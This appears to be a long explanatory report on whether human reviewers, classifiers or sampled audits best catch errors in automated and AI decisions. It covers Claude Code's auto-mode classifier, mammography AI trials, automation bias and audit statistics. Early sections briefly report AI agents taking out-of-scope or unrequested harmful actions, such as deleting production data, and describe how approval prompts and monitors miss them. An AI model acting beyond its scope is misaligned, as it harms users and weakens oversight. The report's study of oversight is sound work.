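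The experiment is strong evidence that the classifier catches far more obviously dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts in an unfamiliar project. It is weaker evidence about developers working on their own systems. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer who recognises the name of the company's main database might catch much more. But dangerous commands are far rarer in ordinary work than in this study, which could make real users less alert than the testers.

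The comparison also depends on which commands are tested. Auto mode missed more than half of the out-of-scope actions in later tests with ambiguous requests, but those tests did not include human reviewers. Users who know which computing jobs are their own could plausibly do better than the classifier there, even if they would do much worse on obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic also reports only recall from its experiment, while a fair comparison needs the false-alarm rates of the testers and the classifier on the other prompts in the same sessions.

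Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The vendor's recording of the testers' choices offers some protection against bias, but an outside team could offer more by choosing the commands and publishing them with the individual results. A modest bias in the choice of commands probably would not reverse a gap this large.

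Reviewers of high-stakes changes are another distinct group. They may see five changes a day instead of a hundred prompts an hour, know the system well and have to answer for an outage. Anthropic still advises reviewing such changes by hand, which is consistent with this difference, but the experiment did not measure how well those reviewers do. A bank or hospital considering automation would need to run the same test on its own staff.

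### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

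These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose people run equal numbers of sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flags all 63 sessions in each mode that contain serious unintended harm. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because those sessions are longer and contain more unusual activity, the share is 2.4%. These shares match the published figures, even though the two modes would be equally safe. If the pipeline instead flagged fewer harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage.

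Users also chose their own mode. Those who followed Anthropic's advice would use manual approval for risky production work and auto mode for the rest, so manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of check worked equally well. The opposite is also possible, because people may leave auto mode running on long, ambitious tasks. Adjusting for project type and session length would help, but Anthropic can't adjust for caution or skill that it never recorded. The grading model may also have judged intent differently in sessions where a user had approved each action.

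The result therefore adds only a little to the experiment. It involves real projects and real harm, which the experiment lacked, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

Randomly assigning willing users to manual or auto mode would prevent their own choice of mode from biasing the comparison, and counting harm over all sessions would avoid relying on flagged ones. Suppose that serious harm occurs in one manual session in 10,000 and that auto mode halves that rate. A trial would need about 470,000 independent sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A popular product could have enough sessions for this, but most organisations would need to combine smaller trials with seeded cases.

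### What the Swedish mammography trial adds

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial in Sweden that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent lower-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

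Because the groups were assigned at random, they should have been similar in age, health and every other respect, including unmeasured ones. The researchers also followed women whom screening had cleared, so they could count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
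| Cancers detected at screening (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in recall was statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers wasn't. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. Because the top of the interval was just inside that limit, they could conclude that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

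*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Recall with AI is then 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Most of the improvement in recall came from the additional cancers found at screening, and only a small part came from fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have appeared in a later round, and others might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

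At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it didn't test removing all human readers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader, which gives an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two and matches the 44% fall in workload. The evidence supports replacing the second reader in most cases, but it doesn't show what would happen without the first, who could dismiss the AI's false alarms and notice cancers it missed.

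A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), compared standard double reading with an AI strategy on the same 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, nobody read the mammograms that the AI rated low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also called back 14.8% more women for further tests, which failed the trial's standard for that outcome. Standard readers still checked every mammogram, so no woman's care depended on the AI alone. Because the AI strategy still used radiologists for about a third of the cases, the trial is evidence for automating decisions about low-risk mammograms, not the whole service.

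Results for people assisted by AI don't predict how the AI would do alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An organisation deciding whether to remove reviewers should therefore compare people alone, people with the system, and the system alone on the same cases.

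### Whether people can provide the oversight that policies require

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people are mostly unable to perform the role these policies give them. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

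An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by having someone approve each decision without examining it. The second kind relies on people to tell when an algorithm is wrong, but Green cites many studies in which they couldn't. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Policies of the third kind often call for explanations of the algorithm's output, but experiments have found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

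Green also objects that nominal oversight protects the people who chose the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Human reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Green mentions a study in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare screening tool. He also doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone. He thinks an agency that wouldn't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve it or stop using it. He also thinks that before an agency adopts an algorithm that relies on human oversight, it should show by experiment that people can oversee it effectively. Poor human performance in Anthropic's study is therefore a reason to distrust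 the approval prompt as a safeguard, but it doesn't make an 11% miss rate acceptable.

One reason oversight fails is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real system would have, so the results show that experts are susceptible to automation bias but not how often it occurs in a clinic.

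People can also be misled when a system fails to flag something. Ten NHS readers working without an AI caught a median of 71% of the cancers it had missed, compared with 39% when they could see its prompts. Suppose an AI misses 20% of cancers and readers act on every one it flags. About 6% of all cancers would go undetected if readers caught 71% of the cancers it missed, and about 12% if they caught 39%. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it shows why an organisation can't calculate the benefit of a second check from how well people perform without the system.

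### Conditions that could make review effective

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats findings like these as design requirements for human review. He lists conditions that reviewers need and a way to check each one. The main ones are:

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Enough time for each decision | Compare the median review time with the time available, and track the queue |
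| The relevant evidence, including the system's uncertainty | Look for missing information in decision records |
| A judgement before seeing the system's verdict | Count how many decisions have a recorded prior judgement |
| Continued alertness | Track the catch rate on seeded faults |
| The ability to do the task unaided | Test reviewers periodically without the system |

Lack of time is often the first reason human review fails. A reviewer who needs two minutes per case can judge 240 in an eight-hour day. A reviewer given 1,000 cases has an average of 29 seconds for each, and training cannot make up for that. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases or admit that most cases get no real review.

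Seeded faults measure reviewers' attention and give them a reason to keep looking. But a reviewer who catches 16 of 20 seeded faults has a measured recall of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%, so one person's monthly scores will vary widely. Pooling results across a team gives a better estimate. The seeded faults also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test.

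Ghanem tests whether a reviewer shares the system's blind spots by comparing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own mistakes with the miss rate on faults that someone else planted. If a reviewer misses 60% of the system's mistakes and 30% of the planted faults, the ratio is 2, and the reviewer is a much weaker check on this system than the planted faults alone would suggest. The two sets need to cover the same kinds of fault, because otherwise the ratio may only show that one set was harder.

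Experiments support some of these conditions. Green and Ghanem both note that asking people to commit to a judgement first can reduce their reliance on wrong advice. Training seems less dependable. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with 20 hours of training in the use of AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. Ghanem offers no experiment on the full set of conditions, and Green calls the possible improvement an open empirical question. The case for effective review is plausible, but an organisation that relies on it should require the same quality of evidence about its reviewers as about its detector.

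Ghanem also predicts that, when volumes are high, auditing a sample of reversible actions will catch more errors than asking someone to approve each one. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with what he predicts about approval, but the experiment didn't include auditing. If auditors check 10% of actions and recognise 90% of the bad ones they check, they find 9% of all bad actions, compared with 5% for the tired approvers. However, auditors find errors only after the action has happened, which is acceptable if someone can undo it but too late to prevent a password from leaking.

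### What happens to reviewers' skill

A comparison made before automation measures reviewers who still practise every day, but those kept as a fallback may get worse once the system handles routine cases. The closest direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% during the three months after. The study covered 1,443 procedures but wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

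Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a mathematical model to show why a better detector can leave people less able to catch errors when it fails. The better the detector, the fewer additional errors human skill prevents while it works, so an organisation that minimises its expected costs pays for less practice. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with a very good detector catches 99.3% of errors in normal operation but only 21.5% when the detector first fails. With a weaker detector, it catches 86.8% in normal operation and 75.0% when the detector first fails.

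If detection stayed at those levels, the better detector would catch more errors overall unless it was out of service more than about 19% of the time. Because the organisation starts retraining at once and the gap narrows, the actual threshold would be higher. The low reserve may therefore be sensible when each error does little harm, but it is much harder to defend when a single bad day could be disastrous or an attacker could choose the moment of failure.

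Retraining takes time, so if an organisation only promises to retrain people when an outage happens, the training will come too late for the first decisions. Gan and Gan calculate that an organisation that loses 10% of its skill each period, and waits four periods for new training to take effect, needs to start with about 37% more skill than its minimum. Some regulators already require regular practice. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume.

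An organisation that plans to fall back on human review should test its reviewers without the detector and compare their results with a baseline from before automation. The test cases should be equally difficult each time. When software takes over the easy cases, reviewers see only the hard ones, so their catch rate on live work can fall even if they are as skilled as before.

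## Estimating error rates from samples at high volume

To learn how many bad decisions take effect on live traffic, an organisation has to audit a sample of real decisions. Collected and planted cases show only how often a detector or reviewer catches a bad decision. A company whose software makes ten million decisions a month can perhaps audit a few thousand of them, so it needs to know how much it can learn from a sample of that size.

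### A simple random audit

In the simplest design, every decision has the same chance of selection, and auditors compare each selected decision with its reference label. If they find k errors in n audits, the estimated error rate is k/n. The upper bound is the highest true rate that is still compatible with finding so few. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend the exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, because the usual textbook approximation works badly for rates near zero. The exact 95% upper bound is the rate u that solves

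P(k or fewer errors in n audits, if the true rate is u) = 0.05

When the auditors find no errors, this becomes (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 audits without an error.

| Errors found in 3,000 audits | Estimated rate | 95% upper bound |
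|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

With one error, an audit needs about 4,700 cases to support the same 0.1% limit. If an organisation checks the results repeatedly as cases accumulate and stops once they look good, the calculation has to allow for those repeated checks. The bounds in the table are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper end after an audit that finds no errors is about 3.7/n.

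The number of audits needed hardly depends on the total number of decisions. Three thousand audits that find no errors support the same bound on the error rate for ten million decisions as for ten billion. The requirement falls only when the sample is a large part of the total, as with 10,000 decisions, which require about 2,600 audits.

Conventional sample sizes are often too small to measure rare errors. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how lawyers and vendors measure document searches, points out that "a margin of error of ±5%" at 95% confidence just means a random sample of 385. If 385 audits find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 0.78%, nearly eight times a 0.1% limit.

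The bound accounts only for random sampling error. If auditors notice only half of the errors, 3,000 audits that find none support an upper limit of 0.2% on the error rate, not 0.1%, so the correction for faulty labellers matters here too. The cases also have to be independent, as in tests of a detector. Klie and colleagues advise people who check labelled text to sample whole sentences rather than individual labels. Similarly, if one software fault can cause errors in every decision about a customer, it is safer to sample customers than individual decisions.

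### Looking where errors are likely

Estimating an error rate takes more audits than showing that it is below an acceptable bound. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how YouTube measures videos that break its rules, Liu says that an estimate needs roughly 100 bad cases to be accurate to within 20%. This is because a count of about 100 typically varies by its square root, 10, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction. At an error rate of 0.1%, finding 100 bad cases takes about 100,000 random audits, or 3,300 hours at two minutes each. For YouTube's rarer policies, random samples often contained no violations at all.

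Auditors can find more errors by concentrating on decisions that a risk score marks as suspicious, but they must correct for this oversampling when they estimate the overall error rate. One method is stratified sampling, in which the organisation divides decisions into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. If 1,000 of a million decisions are bad and the budget covers 10,000 audits, a simple random sample would be expected to include only about 10 of the bad decisions, whereas sampling the suspicious stratum at a higher rate can find more.

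| | High risk score | Low risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Bad decisions (unknown to the auditors) | 900 | 100 |
| Audits | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Decisions that each audit represents | 5 | 124 |
| Errors the audits find on average | 180 | 0.8 |

If the auditors find 180 errors in the high-risk stratum and one in the other, they estimate 180 × 5 + 1 × 124 = 1,024 bad decisions, or 0.10%. In general, if π is the chance that a decision enters the sample and N is the number of all decisions,

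estimated error rate = (1/N) × the sum of 1/π over all errors found

A bad decision with a one-in-124 chance of selection counts as 124 bad decisions if it is selected and as zero otherwise, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the risk score is poor, as long as every decision has some chance of selection and the organisation records that chance.

A simple random sample of 10,000 would find about 10 errors, and its estimate of the error rate would typically be off by about 32%. The stratified sample's estimate is typically off by about 13%, and a simple random sample would need roughly six times as many audits to match it.

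The usual formula for the estimate's uncertainty gives too small a figure when audits of the low-risk stratum find no bad decisions, which has a 45% chance of happening with 8,000 audits. The total estimate is then about 900 bad decisions, and the formula treats the low-risk stratum as if it were known to be free of errors, although by the rule of three it could contain about 370. In Liu's simulation with 1,000 samples, the calculated standard error was likewise on average 40% too small when the low-risk group yielded no bad cases. In another simulation, with five strata, intervals based on the normal curve were unreliable until the sample reached about 100,000. YouTube instead uses a stratified version of the Wilson interval, which in effect adds a small allowance to the count in each stratum.

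Weighting can also make a small audit look large. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports. The audit found no false positives and, after weighting, about 1,477 reports that the model had correctly left out, but people had read only 27 of them. Finding no false positives in 27 reports is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 10%, whereas finding none in 1,477 would have put the limit near 0.2%. The paper warns that its perfect score bounds the rate only loosely.

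### Importance sampling at YouTube and Pinterest

Importance sampling extends the same idea by giving every case its own chance of selection. In Liu's notation, p is a video's weight in the rate YouTube wants to estimate, such as its share of all views, and q is the chance that a single draw picks it. Each violating video in the sample counts as p/q, and the estimate is the average over all draws. Because a violating video is drawn with probability q and counts as p/q, it contributes p on average, whatever q is.

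The choice of q affects only the variance, which grows with the sum of p²/q over the violating videos. Nobody knows in advance which videos those are, so Liu replaces the unknown label with g, the share of violations among videos with the same risk score. The task is then to minimise the sum of g × p²/q while the values of q add up to one. At the minimum, g × p²/q² has to be equal for all videos, since otherwise moving some probability from one video to another would lower the sum. This gives

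q ∝ p × √g

A video that is 100 times as likely to break the rules as another with equal views should be ten times as likely to enter the sample. Sampling in direct proportion to risk would take too many audits away from low-scoring videos, where each violation found has a large weight.

The score cannot always be used directly as g. Developers often train classifiers on data with extra violations, so a score of 0.3 may not mean a 30% chance of a violation. YouTube can estimate g from earlier audits, but if no past violation fell in some range of scores, the estimate there is zero and the system would never sample that range again. One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the sample, between 10% and 50%, without using the score. With a share of 20%, no case can count for more than five times as much as it would in an ordinary sample.

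Late reviews can also bias the result. If reviewers start with the highest-scoring videos, the missing verdicts are mostly for low-scoring ones. Calculating a separate rate for each stratum and weighting it by the stratum's true size corrects this, but only if violating and acceptable videos with the same score are equally likely to be missing. When violations take longer to confirm, the early estimate will be too low.

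YouTube's method more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and made the interval over 30% narrower. Narrowing it that much would otherwise take about twice as many random audits.

Pinterest's daily system uses language models to label posts, which it samples with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score. Dobi and colleagues report that, at the same labelling budget, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. The score decides only which posts the model labels, so a change in Pinterest's enforcement software shouldn't by itself shift the measured rate. The published intervals cover sampling error but not the labelling model's mistakes.

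Finding more violations doesn't always improve the estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting the sampling by the score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score raised the share to a fifth but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because low-scoring violations were so unlikely to be sampled that the few selected dominated the estimate.

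A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 audits have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 199² / (99 + 100²), or about 4, so the hundred audits give about as much information as four equally weighted ones. With the fourth power of the score, the effective sample size fell to about 1% of the nominal one.

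A stale score also makes estimates less precise. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score worse at separating violations from other posts, the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. A team could have seen the problem in the falling number of violations in the sample, but would have missed it by watching only the effective sample size, which barely changed.

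### Estimating what the detector missed

A detector's misses are among the cases it didn't flag, so measuring its recall on live traffic requires auditing those cases too. Suppose it flags 50,000 of 10 million decisions, and audits of the flagged ones show 90% precision, so it has caught about 45,000 bad decisions. Auditors then check 3,000 of the 9.95 million unflagged decisions and find two bad ones.

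- Estimated misses: 2/3,000 × 9,950,000 ≈ 6,600
- Estimated recall: 45,000 / (45,000 + 6,600) ≈ 87%

With two errors in a sample of 3,000, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 0.008% to 0.24%. Across 9.95 million unflagged decisions, that is between 800 and 24,000 misses, so recall could be between about 65% and 98%. This range reflects only sampling error in the audit of unflagged decisions. Uncertainty in the 90% precision estimate adds little, because if that estimate came from 400 audits, its interval would move the estimated recall by less than one percentage point.

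The textbook approximation would put recall between 74% and an impossible 106%, and it understates how low recall could be. With ten times as many audits and 20 errors, the exact interval would still run from about 81% to 92%. Auditors' mistakes matter at this scale too. If they wrongly marked one good decision in a thousand as bad, they would add three false errors to the two real ones in the original sample, and estimated recall would fall to 73%.

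A sample with no errors can be very misleading. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied this problem in legal document searches, where a party has to hand over all relevant files. He warned that a small sample may turn up no missed files and so suggest perfect recall, which gives people who evaluate their own work a reason to check less. In the example above, a team that audited only 300 unflagged decisions would have an 82% chance of finding no errors and reporting a recall of 100%. Small samples tend to overstate recall even when evaluators have no such motive. In one of Webber's scenarios, with 100 documents sampled from each of the retrieved and unretrieved sets, true recall was 25% but the average estimate was 31%.

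Lawyers also quote "elusion", which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines as the share of bad cases among the cases the detector doesn't flag. Here elusion is only about 0.07%, although the detector misses about one bad decision in eight.

An organisation that needs to guarantee a certain recall can use that target to calculate how many decisions to audit. *SemReuse* (2026), a method for reusing stored language-model answers to database queries, calculates how many misses a recall target t allows. If the detector has caught G bad decisions, the limit is G × (1 − t)/t misses. The rule of three then gives the number of audits that must be completed without finding an error.

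| Recall to guarantee | Misses allowed | Clean audits of unflagged decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11,250 | about 2,650 |
| 90% | 5,000 | about 6,000 |
| 95% | 2,370 | about 12,600 |

If the audit finds errors, *SemReuse* checks every item in the most suspicious part of the remaining pool and then repeats the audit on the rest, following an order fixed before sampling.

Extra audits just below the detector's threshold will usually find more misses, but they don't measure the error rate among the rest. If 2,000 audits of the 9.85 million lowest-scoring decisions find no errors, nearly 15,000 errors could remain. Finding enough missed cases is hard. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) planned to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. It struggled to reach its target of 100 confirmed violations, and its estimates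 of recall had wide intervals.

Records an organisation already holds can sometimes narrow the range. Appeals and user reports are too selective to estimate an error rate, but Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that they still set a minimum for the number of errors. If user reports have led reviewers to 9,000 distinct bad decisions that the detector didn't flag, it missed at least that many, so recall in the example is at most about 83%, and lower if further reports reveal more misses.

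Agarwal and colleagues at Meta imagine a platform that promises that at most 3% of its post removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 of a million removals on appeal. The platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of those reversals were themselves unjustified, for example because they rested on new evidence. This calculation works only if the reversals come from the same million removals, rather than from all appeals that finished in the same month. A low number of reversals does not show that the error rate is low, since many people never appeal.

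### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Instead of using the Rogan–Gladen correction, an organisation can adjust a model's error rate by the model's average difference from human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this method its name and its confidence intervals. A model labels all N decisions, and people also label a random n of them:

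estimated rate = the model's error rate on all N decisions + the average of (human label − model label) on the n decisions

Human labels correct the model's bias, whatever its size, but the resulting estimate may or may not be more precise than one based on the human labels alone.

If an error-rate estimate combines human labels y on n decisions with model labels f on N decisions, its variance is Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n, compared with Var(y)/n for human labels alone. When N is very large, adding the model's labels helps only if Var(y − f) is smaller than Var(y). For rare errors, this roughly means the model must disagree with people less often than decisions are bad. If only 0.1% of decisions are bad, a model that is wrong about 1% of good decisions doesn't improve the estimate.

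A later version multiplies the model's labels by a number λ, so that poor labels count for less. The estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the best λ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between human and model labels. The table applies these formulas to a model that catches 90% of bad decisions. A value of 1 means that using the model saves no human labels.

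| Bad decisions | Model's false-alarm rate | Human labels needed, plain method | Human labels needed, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10.0 | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.10 | 0.57 |

The first three rows use the same model. It reduces the number of human labels needed by about 80% when one decision in ten is bad, but by almost nothing when one in a thousand is bad.

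The last column assumes that the best λ is known. In practice, people estimate it from the same scarce human labels, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can give a worse result than ignoring the model. For normally distributed data, using the model helps only if the correlation between its labels and the human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. With 100 human labels, that threshold is about 0.1. Using the same labels to choose λ and calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues suggest choosing λ on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

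Rare errors are a further difficulty for prediction-powered inference. With 300 human labels and an error rate of 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that the labels include no errors. The estimated λ and the estimated error rate are then both zero, however many decisions the model has labelled. The method is therefore most useful for common errors, or in a high-risk stratum where errors are common enough for both people and the model to find.

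A sample-based estimate of an error rate needs fresh human labels from the period it describes. In *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues at Amazon try to avoid that expense when measuring how much customer attention goes to products with faulty descriptions. They measure a classifier's error rates once, then use them to correct its counts in later periods. This is in effect the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it works only if the classifier's error rates stay the same.

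### Passing or failing a batch

Sometimes an organisation only needs to judge whether a batch of decisions, such as one day's output or the trial run of a new version, is good enough. In acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection, auditors check a sample of n decisions and pass the batch if they find at most c errors.

To choose n and c, the organisation sets an acceptable error rate and a higher, unacceptable one, and limits the chance of a wrong verdict at each. For example, a plan might have to pass at least 95% of batches with an error rate of 0.05% and at most 5% of batches with a rate of 0.2%. About 5,900 audits with up to six errors allowed would meet both requirements. A plan that allows no errors needs only 1,500 audits to give the same protection against bad batches, but it would fail 53% of batches with the acceptable rate.

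Auditors can reduce the number of checks with a sequential plan, in which they check decisions one at a time and stop as soon as the number of errors found crosses a limit set in advance for that point. Klie and colleagues compared plans meant to accept text datasets with 1% errors and reject those with 3%. For a dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, the sequential plan took 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for a single fixed sample and at least 803 for estimating the error rate to within one percentage point. The saving was smaller for a dataset with 2% errors, which is between the 1% and 3% rates. The sequential plan with a cap on the number of checks took 462 on average for that dataset, compared with at least 992 for estimating the rate.

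A pass doesn't mean the batch is probably good. If every batch has an error rate of 0.2%, about 5% will pass under the plan above, and all of those will be bad. Acceptance sampling also doesn't reliably measure changes in the error rate or the harm errors do. It suits deciding whether to release one version, but an organisation that has to compare one month with another or set a risk limit needs an estimate.

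### Errors concentrated in small groups

As the card-fraud figures showed, a low overall error rate can hide a much higher one for some cases, and a random audit may not reveal it. Suppose that 1% of a lender's applicants have income from abroad, and that the software gets 5% of their applications wrong but only 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is about 0.06%. A random audit of 3,000 applications would include only about 30 from this group and would have roughly a 16% chance of finding no errors. If it finds none, the lender could correctly report an upper bound of 0.1% overall, but the 30 applications with foreign income would support a bound of only about 10% for that group.

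To show that this group's error rate is below 1%, the lender would need 300 audits from it with no errors. A random sample would have to contain about 30,000 applications to include that many. Selecting 300 directly from the group takes far less work, and the lender can still use them in the overall rate by giving each one a smaller weight. Pinterest stores how many views each sampled post had by country, part of the site and age of content, so it can calculate rates for each from a single daily sample. The intervals are still wide for groups with few sampled posts.

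Comparing groups also requires a measure that doesn't depend on how common bad cases are in each. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) tests whether software can tell which companies belong together. It divides pairs of company names into three groups. True matches made up 97.3% of the pairs in one group and 10.2% in another, so software that answered "yes" to every pair would have an F1 score of 98.6 in the first and 18.5 in the second. The study instead compares recall, which depends only on the true matches in each group.

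Checking many groups raises the chance of false reassurance. If an organisation calculates separate 95% bounds for 20 groups, the chance that at least one true rate lies above its bound can be as high as 64%. To keep that chance at 5%, each bound needs 99.75% confidence. If n audits find no errors, the bound is then about 6/n, rather than the 3/n given by the rule of three. Showing a rate below 0.1% in every group would take about 6,000 clean audits per group, or 120,000 in total. An organisation that can't do this many audits can accept a looser limit for some groups, or keep people reviewing the decisions it can't audit well enough.

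## Setting the rule for when the system may act alone

Audits measure decisions that have already taken effect, and an organisation has to turn those measurements into a rule for future decisions. Most rules start from a score that ranks cases by how likely the system is to be right. The system decides alone when the score is above a threshold, and people review the rest. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors among the automated decisions, but the system also decides fewer cases alone.

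### The trade-off between errors and automation

Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured this trade-off in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, using a small language model that answered 10,705 questions, nearly all about a short passage of text. The model answered 81% of them correctly. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from the model's internal state whether each answer was right, and compared it with two scores that need no training. For each score, the table gives the share of answers that could be automated while keeping those answers at a target accuracy.

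| Target accuracy | Trained classifier | Probability the model gave its own words | Confidence the model stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 71.8% | 0% |
| 95% | 62.1% | 15.4% | 0% |
| 97% | 38.2% | 8.4% | 0% |

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the automation rate. With the classifier, cutting the error rate from 10% to 3% reduces automation by more than half. At the 95% target, automated errors make up about 3% of all answers. Reviewers receive the 37.9% of answers that are not automated. Of these, 43% are wrong, compared with 19% overall, so the threshold also directs reviewers' time to answers that are more likely to be wrong.

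The model's stated confidence failed because it took only eight values and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. It was better calibrated than the classifier, meaning its values were closer on average to the actual share of correct answers. But because 81% of the answers here were correct, a score of 81% for every answer would be perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing which ones to review. Rescaling can correct a score's calibration but can't make it better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

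*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to use the curve. An organisation can set the highest acceptable error rate and automate as many decisions as that limit allows, or it can set the automation rate and minimise errors. The second approach puts no limit on the error rate, though it appeals to a company that has already decided how many reviewers to employ.

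Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the agent and its reviewers together to reach 76% accuracy, clinicians had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

That combined accuracy depends on the reviewers too. If the system automates a share c of cases with accuracy a, and reviewers get a share h of the others right, then

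combined accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × h

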